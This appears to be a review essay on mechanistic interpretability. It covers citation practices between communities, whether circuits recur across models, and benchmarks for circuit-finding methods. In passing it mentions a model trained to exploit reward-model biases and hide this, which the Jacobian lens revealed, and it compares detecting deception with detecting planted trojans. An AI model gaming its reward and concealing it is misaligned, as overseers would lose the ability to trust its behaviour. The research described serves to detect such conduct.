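Some of the criticism came from inside the AI safety community. The critic who called superposition a new name for entanglement had often heard colleagues advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. A survey of interpretability methods that the critic co-wrote had only one subsection out of 21 on circuits, although circuits were probably the community's most popular topic. Readers replied that they had noticed similar gaps in alignment research on human values and on causality.

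This is hearsay, but it comes from someone with no obvious reason to make the community look bad. It also fits the reading lists that newcomers used. Saphra and Wiegreffe give three examples of introductions that treat the literature on language models as starting in 2021 or 2022: a podcast interview with Neel Nanda, Nanda's annotated list of favourite papers, and a reading list on GitHub. Someone who followed the advice and the lists could easily have started a project without hearing of the work on BERT.

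### Why researchers might miss a paper

The two communities published in different places. Mechanistic researchers preferred general machine learning conferences and their own workshops. Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, publicly invited them to submit to ACL venues, and the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel discussion with some of them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Nanda conceded there that the mechanistic community's efforts to engage with academic conferences had not extended to specialist NLP venues. This probably affected citations, since a reviewer at a general conference is less likely to know a BlackboxNLP paper and ask for a citation.

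An ACL rule on preprints also discouraged submissions. Until early 2024, authors could not post a preprint with their names on it shortly before the deadline or during review, which would have bothered researchers used to sharing results at once. The rule helps explain where they published, but it did not stop them from reading or citing ACL papers.

Many of the newcomers also lacked the background that would have led them to the older papers. Since 2021, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) training programme has brought many people into interpretability from outside machine learning. A doctoral student in NLP would normally hear about the best-known BERT studies from a supervisor or in a reading group, while someone who joined through a short programme depended much more on its mentors and reading lists.

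Academics had trouble finding forum posts. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for literature on mechanistic interpretability, they found that much of it had appeared on blogs and forums, which research databases do not list. An early search of one database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" returned only isolated publications from 2010 to 2022, and 23 from 2024. A search for "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 from 2024.

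Differences in vocabulary made earlier work even harder to find. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that many relevant papers never use the word "mechanistic", while many biology and physics papers do. Terms for individual findings also varied, so a search for "attention sink" would have missed the 2019 work that used "no-op" and "null attention".

These causes are plausible, but they don't explain all the clearest omissions. For the attention-sink paper, vocabulary is a better explanation than forum culture. None of them easily explains the omission in the paper on contrast-consistent search, which had an NLP researcher among its authors.

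### How far back do NLP papers cite?

If researchers in every field neglect older work, a missing citation in a mechanistic interpretability paper is weak evidence about that community in particular. Several studies have examined whether researchers neglect older work by measuring citation age, the number of years between the citing paper and the cited one. A 2020 paper that cites one work from 2010 and one from 2000 has a mean citation age of 15 years.

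Bollmann and Elliott (2020), in *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, extracted 264,957 citations from 8,722 papers in the main ACL conferences and journals between 2010 and 2019. The mean age of the citations fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019, and the median fell from 6 years to 3.

The average age of cited works can fall without researchers forgetting older work. Suppose a typical paper cites four works that are 20 years old and 16 that are two years old, for a mean age of 5.6 years. If later papers still cite four 20-year-old works but cite 36 two-year-old ones, the mean drops to 3.8 years.

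ACL papers in 2019 cited about as many works aged 15 years or more as ACL papers in 2010 did. Reference lists grew over that period, mostly through works up to three years old. However, the citations to old works became concentrated on fewer of them. In 2019 the most cited old work was the 2002 paper that introduced the BLEU translation score. Some of the others were neural network papers from the 1990s that no paper in the sample had cited before 2014, so citing an old paper doesn't always mean that a field has remembered it all along.

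*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) covered a much longer period, using about 71,500 papers from the ACL's archive. About 62 per cent of the works these papers cited came from the preceding five years. The share of citations to works at least ten years old peaked at about 30 per cent in 2014 and fell to about 17.5 per cent in 2021.

Reference lists grew by 42 per cent over those seven years. Even if papers had kept citing the same number of old works, the share of old works would have fallen from 30 to about 21 per cent. By this rough calculation, longer lists account for about 70 per cent of the fall, and the rest comes from papers citing fewer old works.

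Singh and colleagues also compared topics, using pairs of words in paper titles. Papers on word alignment and parsing cited some of the oldest work, while those with "language models" in the title cited some of the newest. Interpretability papers on language models would therefore probably cite mostly recent work, whichever community wrote them.

### Growth or forgetting?

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, doubted that NLP had a special problem. They compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields on the preprint server arXiv. The table gives the mean citation age, in years, for seven of them:

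| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | 10.90 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.71 | 7.59 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |
| High-energy physics (phenomenology) | 10.34 | 13.66 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 |

Nguyen and Eger found that citation ages fell sharply in all the AI fields they studied but rose in several slower-growing fields. They think this is a natural result of growth. Submissions to the main ACL conferences rose about fivefold, from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, so a three-year-old paper in 2022 had far more newer work to compete with than one in 2013.

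The mean ages are more trustworthy than some of their other figures. They report that fewer than 4 per cent of NLP citations in 2022 went to works at least ten years old. That's hard to reconcile with a mean age of over six years, or with the 17.5 per cent that Singh and colleagues found for 2021.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, disagreed about growth. They sampled papers from 1980 to 2023 in 20 broad fields, plus NLP and machine learning, using a database of about 240 million papers. NLP had the lowest mean citation age, at 9.44 years, compared with 9.47 for medicine, 9.63 for machine learning, 11.61 for linguistics and 14.90 for history. NLP's tendency to cite older work had fallen by 12.8 per cent from its 2015 peak, compared with 5.5 per cent for machine learning and an average of 2.2 per cent for the 20 broad fields.

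To find out whether growth explained the decline, they divided each field's mean citation age by a measure of its output:

$$\text{adjusted age} = \frac{\text{mean citation age}}{\log(V + 1)}$$

where $V$ is the number of papers. By this measure NLP still declined by 10.4 per cent, and they concluded that growth was not the main cause.

The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because it lowers the adjusted age whenever a field grows. If a field's output rises from 1,000 to 5,000 papers a year and its mean citation age stays at ten years, the adjusted age falls by 19 per cent. A proper correction would leave the adjusted age unchanged in this case, or compare the field's citation age with the age expected from the number of papers available to cite in each year.

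The changing relationship between output and citation age is better evidence. In computer science, the two rose together between 2000 and 2010 (a correlation of 0.62) but moved in opposite directions in the following decade (−0.54). Growth in output alone can't explain both patterns. Something else changed around 2015, and the obvious candidate is deep learning, which made many older methods obsolete. Singh and colleagues give that explanation too.

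The studies differ on the cause and the exact citation ages, partly because they use different collections of papers. But they all find that citation ages in NLP have fallen considerably, and the two that compare fields also find a decline in machine learning. A preference for recent work is therefore not unique to mechanistic interpretability, and it is at least as strong in the field whose researchers made the complaints.

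### Were the BERT papers too old to cite?

A preference for recent work doesn't explain the best-known omissions very well. When Xiao and colleagues wrote about attention sinks in 2023, the studies they left out were only three or four years old. Singh and colleagues found that citations to NLP papers typically peak one year after publication and then halve about every four years. At that rate, a four-year-old paper should still be cited about 60 per cent as often as at its peak.

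Interest in BERT may have faded faster than this once GPT-3 and ChatGPT appeared. A researcher working on Llama in 2023 might have considered even a recent study of BERT out of date. The citation-age studies can't test this because they don't record which model a paper is about.

They also can't directly test the charge against mechanistic researchers, since none of the four separates the two interpretability communities. A direct test would count how often papers from each community on the same topic cite the relevant ACL work, and compare both with machine learning papers in general. Someone would still have to judge which older papers were relevant, which is why Singh and colleagues say that forgetting can't be measured directly.

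Without such a study, the individual findings are the best evidence, and they don't show a clear split between communities. Anthropic's papers generally cite older NLP research, while Li and Subramani, who published at the ACL, did not cite the NLP papers that disputed BERT's layer order.

Research on truth probes best fits the claim that missed citations caused the repetition, because researchers rediscovered problems that the uncited papers had already described. But this is only one line of research.

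### Replies to the complaints

NLP and mechanistic interpretability researchers were each unaware of some of the other group's work. Many NLP researchers did not know about the work on forums, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that mechanistic researchers may have mistaken their absence from the forums for a lack of interest. NLP has also been criticised for insularity. Nguyen and Eger mention a 2023 study which found that NLP papers disproportionately cite other NLP papers.

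Some of the complaints are also milder than they first appear. Belinkov criticised the representation engineering paper but called it important work in the same post. Artzi was writing about an ability of language models, not a missing reference, and conceded that current models probably perform much better than the older systems. Neither of them accused anyone of claiming someone else's result as their own.

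The critic from the safety community sometimes stretched the idea of duplication too far. For example, the critic argued that working out what algorithm a network uses is much the same problem as program synthesis, in which software writes a program that meets a given specification, and that mechanistic researchers had overlooked a mature field. The two problems are related, since both involve searching for a program that explains some behaviour. But one reader objected that "reinventing" was far too strong a word, and that seems right, because researchers can share a problem with another field without repeating its results.

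The critic also described detecting deception in AI systems as almost the same technical problem as detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data. But the critic accepted that many safety researchers already understood the connection and were doing excellent work on trojans. This complaint was about how widely people appreciated the link and had little to do with missing citations.

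A similar exchange took place over finite factored sets, a theory of causality that researchers developed on the Alignment Forum. One reader of the critique said that the theory's supporters had ignored academic work on learning causal variables from data. Another reader couldn't find the theory in the survey offered as evidence and asked for a page number. The first reader then explained that the two approaches were different but addressed the same question. The remaining complaint was that people should read the neighbouring literature before trying to improve on it, which is reasonable advice but a much weaker charge than reinvention.

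Mechanistic researchers have also made some effort to reach academics. In 2023 Nanda described revising a study for a peer-reviewed conference to suit academic interests and language. The revision took a lot of work, but Nanda hoped it would make academics more aware of the field.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for example, credits earlier work carefully. It presents the Jacobian lens, a method for listing the words that a hidden state makes a model more likely to say, and describes it as a refinement of the logit lens, which a pseudonymous author posted on LessWrong in 2020. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* introduced the paper to general readers in July 2026.

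The relation between the two is exact. The Jacobian lens computes

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last hidden state into a score for every token. The matrix $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, averaged over a thousand texts. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The older method therefore assumes that all layers represent information in the same way, and the newer one corrects for differences between them.

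The researchers also tested the two methods on the same model, which others had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. The Jacobian lens listed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words even when the question was unrelated to them, while the logit lens listed neither word.

Readers can see from this what the researchers took from the earlier method and what they added. But they can learn little from it about the dispute between the communities, because the logit lens came from LessWrong, where mechanistic researchers were already sharing their own work.

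## Do the same mechanisms recur in different models?

Some mechanisms recur in different models. Previous-token heads and attention sinks occur both in BERT and in decoder models of many sizes, and induction heads form in decoders of very different sizes. A mechanism's function and the stage of training at which it appears usually recur, but the particular heads and layers vary. Researchers have mostly compared decoders with other decoders, so there is much less evidence that mechanisms carry over from encoders such as BERT to decoders.

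### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the Circuits thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called this universality and listed it as the third of three "speculative claims". As evidence, they reported that four vision models with different designs all had neurons that detect curves and others that detect a boundary between coarse and fine patterns. They described this evidence as anecdotal and noted that others had already suggested the idea under the name "convergent learning".

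They also said that better evidence would require working out what a feature is in each model and then showing that similar weights connect it to similar earlier features. A correlation between neurons in two models doesn't show that they do the same thing, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up the parts of any new model, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

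The argument for universality is that training keeps whatever improves predictions, and some problems have few good solutions. Nearly all text contains repetition, so copying repeated sequences helps any language model, and a previous-token head followed by an induction head is a simple way to do it. Likewise, any head that uses softmax needs somewhere to put unneeded attention.

Networks may solve other problems in many different ways. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks learned entirely different circuits for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examines this result and treats it as only an apparent counterexample to the idea that the same mechanisms recur. But if small networks did learn unrelated circuits for one task, a large model might contain several unrelated circuits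 for the same task.

Universality and missed citations explain different parts of a rediscovery. Later researchers can find the same mechanism because it recurs across models, and they think it is new because they missed the earlier work.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Two models rarely contain exactly the same mechanism, so it matters what "the same" means. Even the number of a head is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so 12 heads could appear in any of 479,001,600 orders without changing the result. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

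| Correspondence | What the two mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | the job they do | both attend to the previous token |
| Positional | their layer, or their relative depth | both sit halfway up the stack |
| Developmental | when they appear in training | both form after 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | how they interact with other parts | both use the output of a previous-token head |
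| Configurational | a region or shape in weight or activation space | both occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott considers only the functional kind strictly necessary, but the others can strengthen the case that two mechanisms are the same. Induction heads largely match across models on the first four. They do the same job in models of many sizes, form at similar times, depend on previous-token heads by definition, and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

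Barez and colleagues draw a coarser distinction, between weak and strong universality. In weak universality, models converge on the same algorithm but may encode it differently. Strong universality would make it easier to apply detailed findings and tools from one model to another.

The claim that BERT's layers follow a fixed order is about position, as is the 25-model probing study that looked for patterns across layers. The claim that BERT's separator and Llama's first token are both attention sinks is about function. The distinction matters because one claim could hold across models while the other failed.

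### Previous-token heads in 36 models

To try out the framework, Trott examined previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of decoders whose developers released copies from throughout training. The study covered four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and nine training runs of each that started from different random seeds. For each head, Trott measured the average attention to the preceding token:

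$$R = \frac{\alpha_{2,1} + \alpha_{3,2} + \dots + \alpha_{n,n-1}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the sentence and $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$. If the weights in a four-token sentence were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the head would score 0.8. The sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to the top head's score in every model explained 95 per cent of the variation over training. In larger models, these heads developed slightly earlier and faster, and the best ones reached higher scores.

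The location of the heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and models of different sizes had little in common beyond a slight tendency for the heads to form in the middle layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same pattern for heads that help Pythia-14M interpret ambiguous words. The ability developed at much the same time in every run, but the key heads were in different layers from run to run.

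The striking agreement on timing may be partly due to the set-up. All these models process the same number of tokens per step, so a shared training recipe might determine the timing. Most of the 16 checkpoints also fall within the first 1,000 steps, with only a few covering the remaining 142,000. And any two curves that stay flat, rise quickly and level off will correlate strongly, even if they differ in detail.

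Trott also measured only attention patterns and did not test what happens when the heads are removed. A head that attends to the previous token may pass on nothing useful, as happens with attention sinks. The study therefore shows that the pattern recurs, which is necessary but not sufficient to show that the heads have the same function in different models. Trott cites Clark and colleagues' work on BERT for the existence of these heads, so the study extends a known finding.

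When one mechanism depends on another, their order can recur across models even if the exact layers don't. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that heads attending mainly to the first token are widespread in decoders with at least 100 million parameters, but never occur in the first two layers. This fits with Gu and colleagues' finding that the first token's hidden state in Llama-3-8B becomes unusually large only around the second layer. Later heads may need that signal before they can use the token as a sink. An induction head likewise has to come after the previous-token head it depends on.

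### Circuits that keep working while their heads change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested causal effects, looking for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at checkpoints throughout training. The four tasks were simple enough for small models and included choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and completing the sentence about John and Mary that Wang and colleagues had used to study GPT-2. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they replaced activations outside it with those from a misleading input.

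The relevant attention heads formed at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the right name into the answer appeared between 2 and 8 billion.

Individual heads did not always keep the same function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences such as the days of the week, but lost this ability late in training just as a head six layers higher became better at it. The model's performance remained stable, so other heads must have compensated.

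To find out whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the final Pythia-160M completes the sentence about John and Mary, and found much the same three steps as in GPT-2. They then measured how much of each step's effect came from the expected heads at each checkpoint. This share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer, and it did not shift dramatically. It was also high in the larger models.

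This is good evidence that the algorithm persists, but with a score just above 50 per cent, a model may also reach the same answer in other ways. The scores also test only for steps the researchers already knew about, so a larger model could use an additional mechanism that the scores don't capture.

The models differed even on this simple task. Pythia-160M lacks the "duplicate-token" heads that help larger Pythia models detect the repetition. Pythia and GPT-2 both contain heads that make an already likely name less likely, but in GPT-2 these heads suppress the right answer and hurt performance, while in Pythia they suppress the wrong answer and help. A list of head types would make the two circuits look more alike than they are.

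All the models in the main experiments belong to one family and share the same training data. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of algorithms, may show less agreement.

### Would two laboratories get the same heads?

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether two teams that train the same design on the same data end up with the same attention heads. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models many times over, with 50 runs each for models of 2, 4 and 8 layers and five runs for models of 12 layers. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the similarities:

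$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \bar{s}_{hj}^{(n)}$$

Here $m$ is the model that contains head $h$, $N$ is the number of runs, and $\bar{s}_{hj}^{(n)}$ is the similarity between the attention weights of head $h$ and those of head $j$ in run $n$, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. A score of 1 means that every run contains an identical head.

In an 8-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the end. Allowing matches in other layers raised the average only slightly. The dip was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, which applies the penalty on large weights differently, made heads in the deeper models much more consistent and hardly changed how well the models predicted text. How consistently heads recur therefore depends partly on training choices that can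 have little effect on performance.

The scores need some care. Suppose two heads both give the first token 90 per cent of their attention and give the remaining 10 per cent to two different tokens. Their similarity is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.99$$

even though the attention that might carry useful information has nothing in common. Heads with sinks can therefore look almost identical. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble others in their own layer more closely than heads in the middle do. It is easier to find a match among similar heads, so part of the dip in the middle may come from this.

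They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had compared attention heads in this way across training runs of decoders. They don't cite Trott's study from the year before, which compared previous-token heads across seeds of Pythia. Trott's measure was narrower, and the two papers are close enough in time that this may be another near-simultaneous discovery.

The hidden states after each attention step were more consistent across models than the heads that contribute to them. Different sets of heads can add up to much the same hidden state, which would explain why models with different heads behave alike.

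Two models can store the same information in different directions. One might represent positive sentiment as (1, 0) and the other as (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 90 degrees turns one into the other, but without that rotation, a probe or steering vector from the first model would fail in the second. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on experiments with a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M, that features in different models match only after a rotation. Sparse autoencoders have a related problem. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that the features in two models' dictionaries have no built-in correspondence.

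### Similar early layers, different late ones

A much wider range of models appears in Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and factual accuracy to 16 decoders from eight families, with up to 72 billion parameters. Most of the results concern the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs. They compared hidden states with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

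$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Each row of $X$ is one model's hidden state for one problem, minus the average over all problems, and $Y$ holds the same for the other model. $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated or enlarged. For example, with three problems and hidden states that have only one coordinate, the values (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2) have a CKA of 1, while (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1) have a CKA of 0.

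Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the model's answer would be right. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They concluded that models encode their input in similar ways but reason differently. They also concluded that findings about early mechanisms such as induction heads should carry over between models, but findings about late ones probably won't.

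However, the paper's own baseline undermines the first part of this claim. Models with random weights had a similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models on the same problems. Untrained transformers have no induction heads but still score this high, so a score of 0.875 can't be evidence that two models share them. The late-layer figure of 0.274 is also uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with another comparison in the paper that gives 0.917 for deep layers.

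The baseline may depend on the models. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) found 30 to 100 times more similarity between encoders trained without labels than between untrained ones. A raw similarity score therefore means little without a comparison with untrained models from the same experiment.

Usama and Chang also tested whether the information models share affects their answers. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were right was accurate 66 per cent of the time on another, only three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the shared information changed 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. The distinction between information a probe can decode and information a model uses is an old one, which they apply across models, citing Belinkov's review of probing.

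Their most surprising result is that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. The argument for universality uses the same reasoning, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. It is also hard to reconcile with reports of different circuits for modular addition, a highly constrained task.

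### Circuits for variants of one task

A circuit may fail to carry over even within a single model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four standard tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence about John and Mary or putting it in the passive. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and tested it on the other versions. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

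$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures the preference for the right answer, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component disrupted. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the one found on the target version by more than random variation would explain.

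| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs (32 per cent). This is weaker evidence against universality than it seems, because each pair involves two transfers, and 172 of the 272 (63 per cent) succeeded. Three-quarters of the pairs also come from one task, the objects in boxes, where a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

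Continuing a repeated sequence, a task researchers use to study induction heads, transferred every time in all three models. Nine pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the idea that mechanisms recur most reliably when a problem has few solutions.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports that searches on varied inputs found different circuits with a common core. Previous-token heads were much more common in that core than elsewhere, as were induction heads in the larger models. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the typical induction pattern were in the core. Heads that attend to the first token were rarer there, as one would expect if they contribute little to copying.

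Neither paper moves a circuit from one model to another. But Rai and colleagues' result matters for such comparisons because two groups may find different circuits simply by using different prompts. In one experiment, they mixed addition with questions about boxes, and the search returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. The circuits found for each task separately had failed almost completely on the other task. A good score therefore doesn't show that a circuit contains only one mechanism, and two circuits with good scores may not contain the same mechanism.

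### From encoders to decoders

Comparing BERT with Llama can't show what causes a difference between them, because they differ in size, age, training data, objective and attention mask. *The Shape of Learning* (2023), for instance, compared the geometry of hidden states in encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa with that in decoders such as Llama-2 and Falcon, but the two groups had been trained on different data.

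A fair test needs pairs of models that differ as little as possible. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) released such a set, called Ettin. It contains encoders and decoders in matching sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 2 trillion tokens of the same data. The two models in each pair differ only in their training objective and attention mask. The release also includes 236 checkpoints per model and the order of the training data.

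Comparisons of paired encoders and decoders have so far mainly measured how well the models do on tasks. Encoders were better at classification and search, and decoders at generating text. Continuing to train a decoder as an encoder for 50 billion tokens did not close the gap. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, a 400-million-parameter encoder beat a converted decoder with 1 billion parameters. Something from the original training evidently persists, but we can't tell from benchmark scores which mechanisms are responsible. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of attention heads or circuits in these pairs.

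Researchers could start with induction by showing the encoder and the decoder a random sequence such as "K Q T B" twice, with the second T blanked out for the encoder. The decoder can find the missing token only by looking for an earlier Q. The encoder could also look for an earlier B, using a head that attends to the next token. BERT has five such heads, but a decoder can't have any because its causal mask hides later tokens. Patching the previous-token and next-token heads separately would show whether the encoder uses the decoder's circuit, a mirror image of it, or both.

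There is evidence that the mask affects what a model can do at a given token. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that decoders score 14.7 percentage points higher on average on multiple-choice questions when the background text comes before the options rather than after them. A decoder can't use later text when it builds its hidden states for the options. The gap almost disappeared in Dream, a model of similar size that can read in both directions within a block of text.

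If an Ettin pair turned out to use different circuits, either the mask or the objective could be the cause, since both differ. Separating them requires models with other combinations. *ENTP* (2024) trained small encoders to predict the next token, keeping attention in both directions over the text so far, but compared their performance with that of decoders, not their mechanisms. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* also compares the performance of the two objectives, not the mechanisms they produce, in a controlled study of 38 models with up to 1 billion parameters.

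Ettin also can't show whether these heads develop at the same time in encoders and decoders. Its checkpoints are 8.5 billion tokens apart, and in Pythia both previous-token and induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens, so they would probably already be present at Ettin's first checkpoint. A study of timing would need new models with earlier checkpoints, but the models could be small. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) trained encoders and decoders of about 127 million parameters on the same 3 billion tokens to compare their question answering. A run of that length would cover the period in which these heads formed in Pythia.

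## Do newer methods find more than older ones?

Some newer methods find more than older ones, especially when researchers use them to intervene on a model or to trace how its parts work together. These methods explain why some repeated findings also added new knowledge, as with induction heads and the cause of attention sinks. But a later paper doesn't establish more just because it uses a newer tool. In several comparisons from 2025, sparse autoencoders, the best-known recent tool, did worse than ordinary probes and other simple methods at tasks that both can perform.

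### The argument from better methods

After the early BERT studies, researchers intervened where they had previously measured correlations, looked for learned features as well as single neurons, and traced circuits where earlier work had described one component at a time. Any of these changes could turn an old observation into a stronger finding. For example, Clark and colleagues had only indirect evidence for their explanation of attention sinks in 2019, while Gu and colleagues later tested the cause by training models with different kinds of attention.

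However, some of the older work went beyond correlation. Radford and colleagues controlled a model's writing with one neuron in 2017, and Lakretz and colleagues switched off neurons and traced the connections between them in 2019. The search for whole mechanisms is older still. Barez and colleagues compare today's circuits with work from the 1990s that extracted finite state automata from recurrent networks. These automata move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols.

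Not all recent work is causal, either. Trott's 2025 study of previous-token heads measured only attention. Ferrando and Voita's 2024 method for finding circuits, information flow routes, includes a connection if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. Since a method's date is a poor guide to whether it is causal, it's more useful to run old and new methods on the same task.

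### Finding circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, did this for circuits. Each method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The researchers keep the top 0.1 per cent, then 0.2 per cent, and so on up to all of them, and patch the rest with activations from a different input. At each size they measure the circuit's faithfulness $f$, which is 1 if the circuit behaves like the whole model. The final score is the average distance from 1:

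$$\text{distance} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. If a method's circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size, it would score 0.1.

The most direct method patches every connection separately, following the procedure that Vig and colleagues used in 2020. This is slow, so newer methods estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching uses

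$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $a'$ is its replacement and $m$ measures the model's preference between the two answers. It can estimate the effects of all the connections in a few passes through the model. A slower version averages the gradient over several steps.

The first three columns below give the distance for completing the sentence about John and Mary (lower is better). The last column shows how well each method picked out the connections of a known circuit that the researchers had trained a model to contain (higher is better).

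| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, several steps | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The newer approximations are an improvement because they work on models where direct patching takes too long. They even beat direct patching on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because direct patching was too slow to run on as many examples. Direct patching also tests connections one at a time, so its results may not predict what happens when many change together.

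Information flow routes, the only method in the table that uses neither interventions nor estimates of their effects, usually did better than random but worse than attribution patching. This is some evidence for causal methods, but the distance score favours them because it measures the effects of patching connections, which they search for. In the test against a known circuit, which doesn't use this score, information flow routes did as well as the slower form of attribution patching. That test covers only one model, but it makes the advantage of causal methods less certain.

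### Locating a concept

The benchmark also tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular piece of information. When adding 17 and 25, for example, a model might represent the carried 1 separately. The researchers take the supposed "carry" features and replace their values with those from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right features, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

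They compared several ways of dividing up a hidden state. For neurons, principal components and sparse-autoencoder features, they trained a mask to select the relevant ones. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and others developed from their earlier interchange interventions, instead learns new directions from examples of the expected swaps. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers:

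| Units | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 | A city's continent, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 76 | 52 | 75 |
| Neurons | 63 | 52 | 63 |
| Principal components | 64 | 47 | 63 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 54 | 41 | 64 |
| Whole hidden state | 43 | 35 | 48 |

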